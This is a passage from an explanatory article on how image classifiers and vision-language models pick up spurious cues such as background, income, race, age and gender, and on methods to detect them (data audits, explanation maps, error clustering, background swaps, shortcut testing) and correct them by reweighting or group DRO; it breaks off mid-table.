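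Some of the gap may come from the labels. Dollar Street files a straw mat under "bed" if a family sleeps on it, and a clay pot under "refrigerator" if it keeps food cool. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) used language models to name the object in each picture and compare that name with the picture's label. On average, 38% of the images under a label didn't match it.

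They then used CLIP to search for images by function instead of by name, for example for an object that provides a place to sleep. For a category with N images, they took the N best matches and calculated the share that belonged to the category. The difference between richer and poorer homes shrank by a median of 6 percentage points for CLIP and 11 for SigLIP 2. But CLIP found fewer correct images overall, because a description such as "an object that cleans dishes" also brought up pictures of dishes. Combining the name with the function improved results for poorer homes but slightly worsened them for richer ones.

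CLIP stayed the same throughout, so this part of the gap depends on the wording of the category. A model that recognises straw mats well may still not recognise one as a bed. *STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict how well models do on unfamiliar data, reports that better models gained more accuracy on higher-income homes than on lower-income ones, so newer models are not closing the gap by themselves.

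### Race, age and sex in medical images

Neural networks can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, even though the image doesn't show skin colour and many radiologists assume that they can't tell race from it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays, including some from hospitals outside the training data, the networks reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. They reached 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

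Gichoya and colleagues then looked for the cue by testing how well each candidate predicted race without the image. Body-mass index reached an AUC of only 0.55, the diagnoses at most 0.61, and age and breast density together 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the X-ray, which include the bones, hardly affected how well race could be predicted from the image, and neither did using images from a single hospital or type of machine. In most cases, one ninth of the image was enough to predict race. The information seems to be spread over the whole image, so there is no obvious region to cover up.

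In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound videos, networks predicted age and sex well at another institution, but their predictions of race were less accurate and didn't transfer. The experiments suggest that the networks were predicting race from other patient characteristics that differ between racial groups. The result for X-rays may therefore not apply to every kind of scan.

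A model that can read race from an image doesn't necessarily use it for diagnosis. Zech and colleagues faced the same problem with hospitals, and had to vary the link between hospital and pneumonia to show that a network relied on that link. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied whether models use demographic traits for diagnosis. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients, six training methods and many settings.

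They measured how much each model's rate of missed illnesses differed between groups. They also froze the encoder and trained a new final layer to predict age, race or sex from its output. The more accurate these predictions were, the more demographic information the encoder's output contained.

The rate of missed illness differed between age groups by as much as 30 percentage points on some tasks. Models that kept more demographic information also tended to have larger differences between groups. On a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation, the correlation was 0.82 for age in recognising healthy X-rays, 0.71 for race in finding fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in finding a collapsed lung.

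Those correlations are consistent with a demographic shortcut, but they come from comparing finished models, and something else about the training could raise both numbers. Comparing training methods gives better evidence. One method, DANN, penalises a network if another program can tell the patient's group from the network's internal numbers. On new X-rays from the same source, some models trained this way had almost no gap in missed cases of enlarged heart, with about the same overall performance. That points to reliance on age. GroupDRO also closed the gap, but it gives more weight to the groups on which the model does worst, so its success is equally consistent with a shortage.

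In the Boston data, 13.8% of the images show people aged 18 to 40 and 15.1% show people over 80, yet the ordinary models' rates of missed enlarged hearts differed by about 20 percentage points between these groups. The total number of images in each group can't explain that gap. But an enlarged heart is much rarer in young adults, so images of young patients who have one may still be scarce, like images of waterbirds on land. In such data, age is a useful cue because there are few counterexamples, and the two explanations are hard to separate even in principle.

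The gaps also depended on the hospital. Yang and colleagues tested the models on X-rays from other places and measured how fairness there correlated with fairness in Boston, for 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient trait. The correlation was negative for five combinations, so the models that treated groups most equally in Boston tended to treat them less equally elsewhere. Models that kept less demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), which summarizes later work, cautions that removing this information doesn't guarantee fair behaviour.

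Recent studies have tested several other explanations for unequal diagnosis:

- **Too few images.** In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a network did best on patients aged 40 to 64 and worse on younger and older ones, in line with their shares of the training data. It also did better on men than on women in all three datasets. One of these was the Spanish collection PadChest, where Yang and colleagues counted slightly more images of women, so the make-up of that collection can't explain the difference there.
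- **Unreliable labels.** *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) compared how often radiologists disagreed with the majority diagnosis. The rates were similar across groups of patients, so uncertain labels are probably not a major cause.
- **Different rates of disease.** *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) resamples the test images so that every group has equal weight and disease rates don't distort the comparison. This makes the measured gaps easier to interpret, though it doesn't reveal which features a model uses.

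*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compared a vision-language model for chest X-rays with board-certified radiologists. Across five datasets, the model more often missed illness in women, younger patients and Black patients, and its gaps were consistently larger than the radiologists'. Harder images are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because they should affect radiologists too. The model's internal representations also contained more information about race than radiologists could read from the images. However, the comparison doesn't distinguish the effect of a demographic cue from that of a shortage of suitable training images.

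### Gender when the picture doesn't show it

A May 2026 study by Marin-Llobet and colleagues removed the person's appearance as evidence of gender. They used an image generator to make over 800 pictures of people in 15 occupations, with faces missing or hidden, and a human annotator discarded any picture with visible signs of gender. If a model's gender label depended only on the scene, it should be "female" for a flower shop or hair salon and "male" for a building site.

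Of the four models, only LLaVA regularly mentioned gender when just describing the pictures. It called 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners men. The next table shows the percentage of pictures for which each model answered "male" when it had to guess the gender.

| Occupation | Women in US workforce (%) | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
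| Pilot | 7 | 63 | 58 | 88 | 88 |
| Scientist | 49 | 88 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Florist | 66 | 85 | 83 | 88 | 82 |
| Cleaner | 86 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Nurse | 87 | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92 | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
| Babysitter | 93 | 72 | 72 | 97 | 83 |
| Preschool teacher | 97 | 40 | 47 | 73 | 53 |
| Makeup artist | 98 | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

The scene clearly affects the answers, since all four models answered "male" far less often for makeup artists than for construction workers. But the answers don't follow the occupations closely. Both Qwen models guessed "female" more often for pilots than for hairdressers. This fits the general tendency to answer "male" already noted for these models, which only some scenes overcome. A milder form of this tendency was also noted for the snowboarder study's kitchen pictures.

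The faceless figures in the generated pictures still have a build and clothes. If the generator tends to draw men, the models could be responding to those cues despite the annotator's check. Marin-Llobet and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the test with real photographs, but they used only ten pictures of construction workers and ten of a mixed set of nurses and doctors.

They also looked inside the models. These models cut a picture into patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers, which then passes through many layers. At every layer, the researchers compared each patch's numbers with those for words such as "mother" and "father" and found the 20 closest words. The score for a patch is

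(female words − male words) / 20

so 13 female words and 7 male ones give 0.3. They averaged the strongest 5% of patches to get a score for the picture.

For construction workers and firefighters, the score leaned male from the early layers to the last. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, it leaned female in the middle layers, then fell sharply, in some cases to the male side. For nurses and makeup artists, it stayed female to the end but weakened. The models never leaned male internally for an occupation and then answered mostly "female". So for several occupations, the models picked up a female association from the picture that largely disappeared before the answer.

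In a flower shop, the scene pushes the network's middle layers towards "female", but something later in the network pushes the answer back towards "male". The scene therefore only partly explains which gender the model gives, and a developer who removed every cue from the scene might get even more "male" answers.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues checked where this pattern comes from. Qwen2-VL already showed a milder form of it before instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, so instruction tuning seems to strengthen the pattern but not create it. When the input was an occupation's name without a picture, the female association of words such as "nurse" grew towards the last layers, so the late drop depends on the image.

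Changing only one colour in a picture gave the clearest evidence of a cue, because nothing else could have caused the change in the score. Giving construction workers a pink hat roughly halved the score's lean towards male, and giving nurses pink scrubs instead of blue ones more than doubled its lean towards female.

Another experiment tested whether the internal association affects the answers. When the researchers removed the direction that separates female from male words at a single middle layer of Qwen2-VL, the share of nurses it labeled female fell from 65% to 30%, and the share of preschool teachers fell from 60% to 40%. Each occupation had 20 pictures, so the labels changed for a net seven nurses and four teachers. In a separate test on occupations where the models mostly answered "male", adding a female direction raised the share of "female" answers from about 22% to 100%, while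 a random change of the same size had almost no effect. These results show that the middle layers influence the answer, but they don't identify the later step that weakens the female association.

The cause of the male lean is also unknown. Marin-Llobet and colleagues doubt that an excess of men in the training data explains it, because the lean appears even for occupations that are mostly female. But they didn't count the women and men in that data, and an overall excess of men could make these models lean male across occupations, including the mostly female ones.

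### Examples in the prompt

Gender errors can also depend on the worked examples that many vision-language models accept before the actual question. Each example consists of an image and the desired answer. In a September 2026 study, Xiang and colleagues gave six models two to eight such examples and varied the gender of the people in them. They sampled the examples for each gender mix five times.

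Giving models examples of only one gender generally shifted their errors to the other. The effect was largest when models had to choose between "his" and "her" for someone at work. Without examples, MiniCPM's error rate was 27.5 percentage points higher for women than for men. After eight examples of only women, it was 27.2 points higher for men. In pictures of two people, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of women after eight examples of men, and for 9.7% after eight examples of women.

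In captions, the shift was in the same direction but small. Phi-3.5's error rate for women was 2.25% after eight examples of men and 0.79% after eight examples of women. When three of the models answered general questions about pictures, the gender of the people in the examples made almost no difference. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the examples matter only if the answer contains gendered words.

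The test pictures stayed the same, so neither their scenes nor a shortage in the original training data can explain these shifts. The examples contained gendered words as well as people, so a model may simply have repeated those words. To test the role of the pictures, Xiang and colleagues kept the example captions and replaced the photographs with generated ones. Among captions that mentioned gender, the gap between women and men usually narrowed, but never by more than 0.9 points, so the words probably account for much of the effect.

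Developers often choose examples automatically by searching for images similar to the new one. Xiang and colleagues searched a pool of 538 images of men and 267 of women. With Phi-3.5, the examples chosen this way led to a gap of 2.25 or 2.35 points to women's disadvantage, depending on the search method, compared with 1.88 points when the examples showed only men. Using a pool with equal numbers of women and men removed only part of the problem. If most pictures that resemble a motorcycle scene show men, the search would bring that link with gender back into the prompt, though the study didn't test this explanation separately.

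## Finding the cue a classifier relies on and confirming it

Much of the evidence on race and region was inconclusive because nobody had changed the suspected cue on its own. A developer who has the model and its training data can usually get stronger evidence in four steps: audit the data, look at explanation maps, search the errors for patterns, and change the cue to see whether the model's answers change. The first three steps help the developer decide which cue to test, but only the last can confirm that the model relies on it.

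It is easy to claim more than a test has established. The table separates three findings that people often treat as one.

| Finding | How to establish it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The data contain a cue | Show that something other than the core feature predicts the label | Whether a model trained for the task learns it |
| The model encodes the cue | Predict the cue from the output of the model's encoder | Whether the model's answer uses that information |
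| The model's answer depends on the cue | Change the cue, keep everything else the same and compare the answers | How often this causes errors in real use |

### Step 1: Audit the data

The audit starts with counting how often each object or setting appears with each label. Some datasets, such as COCO, already have the annotations needed for this. For others, a developer can use captions, including ones written by a vision-language model.

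Zhang, Fryer and colleagues (2025), in *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks*, automated this kind of count. Their method, CSBD, extracts noun phrases from the captions and merges those with similar meanings, so that "beaming smile" and "wide smile" count as one feature. For each pair of features, it then calculates

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(a₁a₀b₁b₀)

where n₁₁ is the number of images with both features, n₀₀ the number with neither, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ the numbers with only one of them. The totals a₁ and a₀ count the images with and without one feature, and b₁ and b₀ do the same for the other. φ is zero if the features appear together only as often as chance would produce, and 1 if neither ever appears without the other. A person then goes through the strongest links and discards harmless ones, such as the link between a smile and visible teeth.

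When a label is rare, φ can be low even if the cue is strong. In COCO, φ for kites and people is only 0.102, yet people appear in 92.4% of the kite images. If 2% of all images contained kites and half of all images contained people, the same 92.4% share would give a φ of only 0.12. It therefore helps to also check what share of each label's images contain the feature, and how many images don't contain it.

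Captions also leave things out. When Zhang and colleagues compared 20 caption features with COCO's object labels, the correlation was only 0.545. Captions were more reliable for measuring the links between features, where the values calculated from captions and from labels had a correlation of 0.781. Captions therefore seem good enough to find suspicious pairs of features, but not to decide which group an individual image belongs to.

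Counting only finds features that somebody has named. To find out whether anything else predicts the label, a developer can remove the object or person from every image and train a new model on what is left. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022) did this for gender in COCO and OpenImages, another large photo collection. Meister, Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to predict the gender that annotators had perceived, and tested it on images altered in the same way as its training images. The table gives the AUC as a percentage, where 50 is chance. A score of 58 means that, given a random woman's picture and a random man's picture, the model rates the woman's picture as more likely to show a woman 58% of the time.

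| What the image still shows | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 93.4 | 81.1 |
| Person on a black background | 92.7 | not tested |
| Background, with the person's outline filled in | 79.6 | not tested |
| Background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8 | 63.1 |
| White silhouette of the person on black | 74.8 | not tested |
| White rectangle on black | 58.0 | 62.2 |

The choice of mask strongly affects the score. Filling in the person's outline leaves their silhouette, which scored 74.8 even without the background. A rectangle hides the shape but still shows the person's size and position. In COCO's training images, women fill 18% of the picture on average and men 13%. To judge how much the background adds, one should therefore compare 70.8 with 58.0, the score for the rectangle alone, rather than with 50. In OpenImages, the background may add little, since the rectangle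 alone scored almost as high as the rectangle with the background around it. However, the score for the rectangle alone fell to 58.7 when Meister and colleagues masked with white pixels instead of black ones.

They also reduced the images to much simpler information. A classifier given only the positions of 17 points on the body, such as the joints, scored 64.8 in COCO. The score fell to 58.0 after they scaled every pose to the same size and centred it. Men more often appeared small and in action, and women larger and standing still. The position of the person's centre alone was almost useless, with a score of 51.5.

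Colour was surprisingly informative. A simple model given only the average amounts of red, green and blue in each picture scored 58.0 in COCO and 59.1 in OpenImages. With COCO's images shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, the network scored 61.9 in colour but only 51.9 in greyscale. This is probably partly because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear in close-up.

A classifier given only a list of which of COCO's 80 objects were in the picture scored 75.4. Skateboards, ties and snowboards most strongly predicted men, and hair driers, handbags and teddy bears most strongly predicted women. With only ten objects chosen at random, the classifier still scored 58.0, and with thirty it scored 66.8. The cue therefore didn't depend on a few objects, and deleting the most stereotyped ones from a collection would leave plenty of others.

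The larger number of men in COCO doesn't explain these results. On a version with equal numbers of women and men, a network shown only the background, with a rectangle over the person, scored 69.4, close to the original score. Some of the cues also occur in OpenImages, since a network trained on COCO's masked images scored 60.7 on masked images from OpenImages.

Meister and colleagues conclude that removing every trace of gender from such collections is largely infeasible. They also examined an existing method that trains a network to delete the pixels that reveal gender, and found that 76.8% of the deleted pixels lay outside the person. This doesn't show that the method was more likely to delete background pixels than pixels of the person, because the background is usually much larger. But the method deleted about a fifth of the background, which may include things a model needs to recognise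 objects.

All of this concerns the data. A network trained to predict gender can improve its predictions by using weak cues, while a network trained to recognise bicycles may ignore them. Meister and colleagues also note that a model trained on a collection for another task won't necessarily use a cue found in that collection.

### Step 2: Look at explanation maps

An explanation map gives a first idea of which parts of an image a particular model uses. LIME, the method from the husky study, needs only the model's outputs, so it works with any classifier. As Ribeiro and colleagues describe it, LIME explains one prediction at a time:

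1. Divide the image into patches of neighbouring, similar pixels.
2. Make many copies of the image, grey out a random selection of patches in each, and record the probability f that the model gives to the label.
3. Give each copy a weight π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original image and σ controls how quickly the weight falls. Copies close to the original count most.
4. Find the simple formula g that best matches the model on these copies. g adds up one number for each visible patch, and the fit minimises the sum of π(f − g)² over all copies. Only a limited number of patches, for example ten, may have a number other than zero.
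5. Show the patches with positive numbers, which raised the probability of the label.

LIME explains an answer only by selecting patches of the image, which limits what it can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels every sepia-toned picture "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no selection of patches can explain the label. LIME's simple formula may also match the model poorly, even close to the original image. LIME can measure this fit, and a developer should check it before interpreting the highlighted patches.

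Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, uses the inside of the network instead. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a set of small grids, each of which records where in the image a learned pattern appears. In VGG-16, a common older network, each grid has 14 by 14 cells. Grad-CAM turns these grids into a map as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the grids Aᵏ.
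2. Choose a label and calculate how much its score y would change if the value in each cell rose slightly. This is the gradient ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ for the cell in row i and column j.
3. Average these gradients over the Z cells of each grid to get its importance, αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
4. Add up the grids, each multiplied by its importance, and set negative values to zero: L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image and lay it over the picture.

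Grad-CAM takes one pass through the network and part of a pass back, whereas LIME needs thousands of runs, but its maps are coarse and only approximate what the network uses. Selvaraju and colleagues compared the maps with how much the label's score changed when they covered parts of the image. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation between the two was 0.254, where 1 would mean that both put the regions in the same order. This is weak agreement, although other methods did worse.

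They also describe a case where the maps helped. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on the top 250 image search results for each. It did well on other search results but reached only 82% accuracy on their test images. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network had labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they swapped more female doctors and male nurses into the training set, a retrained network reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set.

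A bright patch on a face doesn't show whether the classifier is relying on gender, age or expression. The pattern of errors and the count of women and men pointed to gender as the likely cue, and a developer could have made that count without any map. The students in the husky study could also easily notice the cue once LIME had marked it, since anyone can recognise snow.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested post hoc explanations when the user doesn't know which cue to look for. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a cue to the images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a model relied on a cue, they added the cue to images the model had placed in other classes. They counted the model as relying on the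 cue if more than 85% of those images switched to the class with the cue, and as normal if every cue switched fewer than 10%.

They then compared maps from both kinds of model, using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated pictures and 1 for identical ones. When the tag was in a hand X-ray, maps from models that relied on it scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that marked only the tag. Maps from normal models, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same ideal. On the dog photographs, the ranges overlapped, at 0.71 to 0.88 for models that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for normal models. A map can therefore highlight a tag that has no influence on the answer, probably because a tag stands out in any picture. The maps did not reliably reveal the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

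When the images contained no tag, the maps did not clearly show that the model relied on one. For three of the four map methods, the maps from models that relied on the tag were rather different from those of normal models, with a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42. But someone given a single model has no normal copy to compare it with.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. The researchers warned one group about possible cues but not the other. Without a warning, the median rating for a classifier that relied on a cue was 4 if people saw only its predictions and 3 if they also saw maps, so the maps made people more cautious but not enough to reject the classifier. With a warning, the median was again 3 with maps and fell to 2 only with TCAV, which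 measures how much a model's answers depend on a concept the user names beforehand.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied within the year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), testing whether maps contain evidence that people overlook. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a separate program on maps from 70 models of each kind and tested it on maps from the remaining 60. On dSprites, a collection of simple computer-drawn shapes, the program correctly identified the kind of model for 72% to 83% of the maps. On 3dshapes, a similar collection of three-dimensional scenes, it was right for about 99% or more. Its accuracy on 3dshapes was almost as high for images that lacked the cue and came from unrelated classes, where a person would find nothing suspicious in the maps.

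This finding changes the explanation of the earlier result more than its practical consequence. The maps contained evidence that people couldn't see. Cardozo and colleagues' program detected it, but the program had been trained on 140 models labelled with the right answer. Someone who doesn't yet suspect a cue can't build that training set, and nobody has shown that a program trained on one cue would recognise another.

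Maps are therefore most useful for checking a specific suspicion. Adebayo and colleagues recommend choosing images that contain the suspected cue and making the map for the label linked to it. Because of the false alarms, it also helps to make the same maps for a second model that can't have learned the link, such as one trained on other data. If both models' maps highlight the tag, the first model's map is not evidence that it relies on the tag.

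### Step 3: Search the errors for patterns

A model that relies on a cue should make more errors on counterexamples, so its errors can help identify the cue. A developer can collect the images the model gets wrong, group similar ones and describe what each group has in common. The developer also has to compare these images with the ones the model gets right. If 80% of the misclassified cats are on couches, that means little without knowing what percentage of the correctly classified cats are on couches too.

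BPA forms the groups by clustering images according to the numbers that the model's own encoder produces, then looks for clusters where the model does badly. This can pick up features that nobody has thought to name, but a person has to look at each cluster and guess what its images share. CSBD instead clusters phrases from the captions, so every group comes with a description, such as "couch" or "city street". Because CSBD looks for correlations in the data without measuring the model's errors, the developer still has to compare the model's accuracy with and without each feature.

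That comparison can give very different results for links that look equally suspicious. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy for kites was 97.9% when people were in the picture and 94.7% when they weren't. For receding hairlines in CelebA, accuracy was over 99% for people with grey hair and 18.6% for people with dark hair.

The two methods were also compared indirectly. Each method used the groups it had found to adjust how often training drew each image, and the comparison measured how well the retrained classifier did on its worst group. A method that has found the right cue should improve performance on that group more.

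| Label and suspected cue | Standard training (%) | After BPA (%) | After CSBD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, couch | 84.9 | 85.3 | 90.6 |
| Cat, keyboard | 94.8 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| Dog, frisbee | 88.3 | 85.4 | 90.3 |
| TV, chair | 72.6 | 75.8 | 84.2 |
| Kite, person | 93.7 | 92.1 | 94.5 |
| Receding hairline, grey hair | 18.6 | 35.1 | 33.7 |

CSBD did better than BPA in 11 of the 12 pairs that Zhang and colleagues tested. In several cases, BPA did worse than standard training on the worst-performing group. Zhang and colleagues examined the cat classifier's internal numbers and concluded that BPA's clusters had not separated the images with couches from those without.

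The comparison favours CSBD, however, because Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs from links that CSBD had found, specified which link it should correct, and then measured accuracy on that link. BPA was run without this information and may have corrected a different fault. The results show that a description in words is useful once a person has picked the right one, but not which method finds more unknown cues. CSBD can't find a cue that captions never mention, such as a camera's compression setting. Clustering images by the numbers the model computes for them might reveal it.

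Any pattern found this way needs to be tested on new images, because with enough descriptions, some will fit the errors by chance. A description may also fit because it is correlated with the real cause. For example, cats on couches may also be larger in the picture, better lit and seen from the front.

### Step 4: Change the cue and compare with a harmless edit

Researchers can confirm a cue by keeping the object and changing only what is around it. But every edit also has side effects. Cutting out a dog and pasting it onto a beach leaves rough edges, and a model may fail because of those edges rather than the beach. The test therefore needs a second edit that causes the same damage but leaves the cue in place.

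Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues show in *Noise or Signal* (2020) how to test whether a classifier relies on an image's background. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, fish and vehicle, with 450 test images each. They then cut out the objects with a standard program and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In one version, the new background came from another image of the same class, so a fish appeared against another fish's background. In the other, it came from an image of a random class. Both versions contain the same rough edges and small remains of the original scene, so the difference in a classifier's accuracy between them measures the effect of the background.

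The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks. One learned only the nine classes, and the other had ordinary ImageNet training.

| Test images | Trained on the nine classes (%) | Trained on all of ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3 | 96.2 |
| Background from the same class | 89.9 | 82.3 |
| Background from a random class | 75.6 | 76.3 |
| Background only, without the object | 43.6 | 17.8 |

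Compared with the proper control, in which the images are also cut and pasted, random backgrounds lower accuracy by 14.3 points for the network trained on nine classes and only 6.0 points for the other. Comparing them with the original photographs instead gives a drop of about 20 points for both networks, which would wrongly suggest that they rely on backgrounds equally. Most of the second network's drop in that comparison comes from the cutting and pasting.

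Some random backgrounds come from the correct class, which makes the test slightly too easy. When the background always came from a wrong class, the nine-class network's accuracy fell further, to 71.2%. Counting how often the answer changes to the background's class also helps, because an edit that merely confuses the model would produce a variety of wrong answers. With the most misleading insect background, a nine-class ResNet-50 classified 52% of non-insect objects as insects.

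Xiao and colleagues also searched a large number of backgrounds for the worst one for each object, and found that at least one background misled the network for 87.5% of the objects. This figure is not an error rate, though people sometimes quote it as one, and it gives little indication of how often such pairings occur in ordinary photographs.

Masks can reveal information here too, as in the gender study. A network trained only on cut-out objects still classified about 23% of the background-only images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. It had probably learned typical object sizes, and the filled-in area still shows the size of the missing object.

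Among the networks Xiao and colleagues tested, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were generally better at classifying images from the background alone, yet a wrong background misled them less. A model can therefore get better at extracting a cue while relying on it less, so showing that a model encodes a cue doesn't confirm that its answers depend on it.

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) replaced the two kinds of background with a scale. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, pasted in objects from 918 classes, and ranked every pairing by the distance between the pasted object's class and the scene's original class. A classifier stores a list of numbers for each class, and the distance between two classes is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their lists, averaged over ten classifiers after rescaling.

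Bersch and colleagues tested 35 models, including CLIP and other recent designs. Accuracy fell in all of them as the distance between object and background grew, with a drop of about 9 to 19 percentage points from the closest pairings to the most distant. The closest pairings serve as the control because their objects were also pasted onto the backgrounds. The decline remained after the researchers accounted for the object's size and position and for differences between individual objects and backgrounds.

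The results depend on how one decides that a background is unusual, though. Measuring distance by the meaning of the class names instead changed the shape of the curves. For a minority of backgrounds, more often scenes with signs of human life than natural ones, accuracy rose as the pairing became stranger. A developer who picks a few odd-looking backgrounds by intuition could easily get an unrepresentative result.

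They also looked inside one of the models, a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and combines information from them to produce an answer. In some failures, many patches indicated the correct object but the final answer was wrong. Using the patches to re-rank the possible answers raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the images they had analysed. But in most of the additional failures at larger distances, the patches showed little sign of the object, so the model's failure to use information it had encoded explains only part of the drop.

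Tests of bias between groups of people also need a control, since even a weak blur of the background can shift a bias score.

### When nobody can edit the cue: shortcut testing

The signs of a patient's age, like those of race, may be spread over the whole X-ray. Researchers can't cut them out and paste in those of another age, so the alternative is to change the model.

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that varies how strongly a medical model encodes an attribute such as age, then checks whether the model's fairness changes as the encoding does. One way to vary the encoding is to add a second output that predicts the patient's age. Training can then reward the encoder for making age easy to predict, or penalise it for doing so, as the DANN method does in the chest X-ray study by Yang and colleagues.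 This produces a series of models that are trained for the same diagnosis on the same patients but encode age to different degrees.

For each model, the developer measures how accurately a simple program can predict age from the encoder's output, and how much the rate of missed illness differs between younger and older patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this gap rises steadily from 4 percentage points in the models that encode age most weakly to 20 points in those that encode it most strongly. That would be good evidence that the diagnosis depends on age. If the gap stays at about 12 points throughout, the models may still encode age, but something else probably causes the gap, such as a shortage of young patients with the disease.

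Yang and colleagues found correlations by comparing finished models. Training a series of models and changing only how strongly the training pushes them to encode age gives stronger evidence, because it removes most other differences between the models.

Penalising the encoder for revealing age can also destroy signs of disease that are more common in older people. The gap in error rates between age groups may then shrink simply because the model has become worse for the group it used to serve best, so the developer has to report each group's error rate as well as the gap. The models in the series also have to differ enough in how easily age can be predicted from them. If age remains easy to predict in every model, a constant gap doesn't rule out age as the cue.

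Even when the test clearly shows that a diagnosis depends on age, that dependence may not be a fault. Many diseases become more common with age, and a doctor may reasonably take a patient's age into account. Whether the dependence is a fault depends on whether the link between age and disease will hold for the patients on whom the hospital uses the model.

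## Reweighting and retraining when counterexamples exist

Once a developer has confirmed that a classifier relies on a cue, the easiest repairs use the counterexamples already in the training data. They give these images more weight, either when training the whole network or when retraining its last layer, so they fail if the data contains no counterexamples. The methods differ mainly in how many group labels they need. Some need one for every training image, some need them for only a small set of images, and some try to find the counterexamples without any.

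### When every training image has a group label

The simplest method is subsampling, which means discarding images until all groups are the same size. The smallest of the four groups in Waterbirds has 56 images, so only 224 of the 4,795 training images remain. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% for subsampling and 74.9% for standard training. So few images are probably enough because the network has already learned general visual features from ImageNet.

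Reweighting keeps all the images but multiplies each image's loss by a weight. To give every group the same total weight, the weight for group g is

w_g = n / (m · n_g)

where n is the number of training images, m the number of groups and n_g the number of images in group g. On Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land gets a weight of 4,795 / (4 × 56) = 21.4. Each landbird on water gets 6.5, each waterbird on water 1.1, and each landbird on land 0.34. One waterbird on land therefore counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. With these weights, the rule that reads only the background is right half the time instead of 95%, so it no longer helps the network lower its loss. Drawing images from each group equally often during training has the same effect on average.

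Balancing groups in this way removes the cue, which balancing by gender alone did not do in the snowboarder study. However, the number of groups grows quickly with the number of cues. Two labels and ten cues with two values each make 2,048 groups, or about two images per group in a dataset the size of Waterbirds.

Equal weights don't guarantee equal results, because some groups are harder to learn than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks, adjusts the weights during training. It looks for the network θ that minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

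min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where the sum covers the images xᵢ with labels yᵢ in group g, and ℓ is the usual loss. Training on only the worst group at each step would be unstable, so each group gets a share q_g of the total weight, and the shares change gradually. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, write one step as follows:

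1. Calculate the current average loss L_g of each group.
2. Update the shares: q_g ← q_g exp(ηL_g) / Σₕ qₕ exp(ηLₕ), where η sets how fast they change.
3. Change the network a little to lower Σ q_g L_g.

With η = 0.01, suppose waterbirds on land have a loss of 2.0 and landbirds on land have a loss of 0.1. Each step then raises the ratio of the waterbirds' share to the landbirds' share by about 1.9%, and after 100 such steps the ratio is 6.7 times its starting value. As the network improves on waterbirds on land, their loss falls and their share grows more slowly.

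Sagawa and colleagues compared the methods, choosing each model's settings and stopping point by its worst-group accuracy on a validation set.

| Training | Waterbirds: worst group (%) | Waterbirds: average (%) | CelebA: worst group (%) | CelebA: average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.7 | 97.0 | 47.8 | 94.9 |
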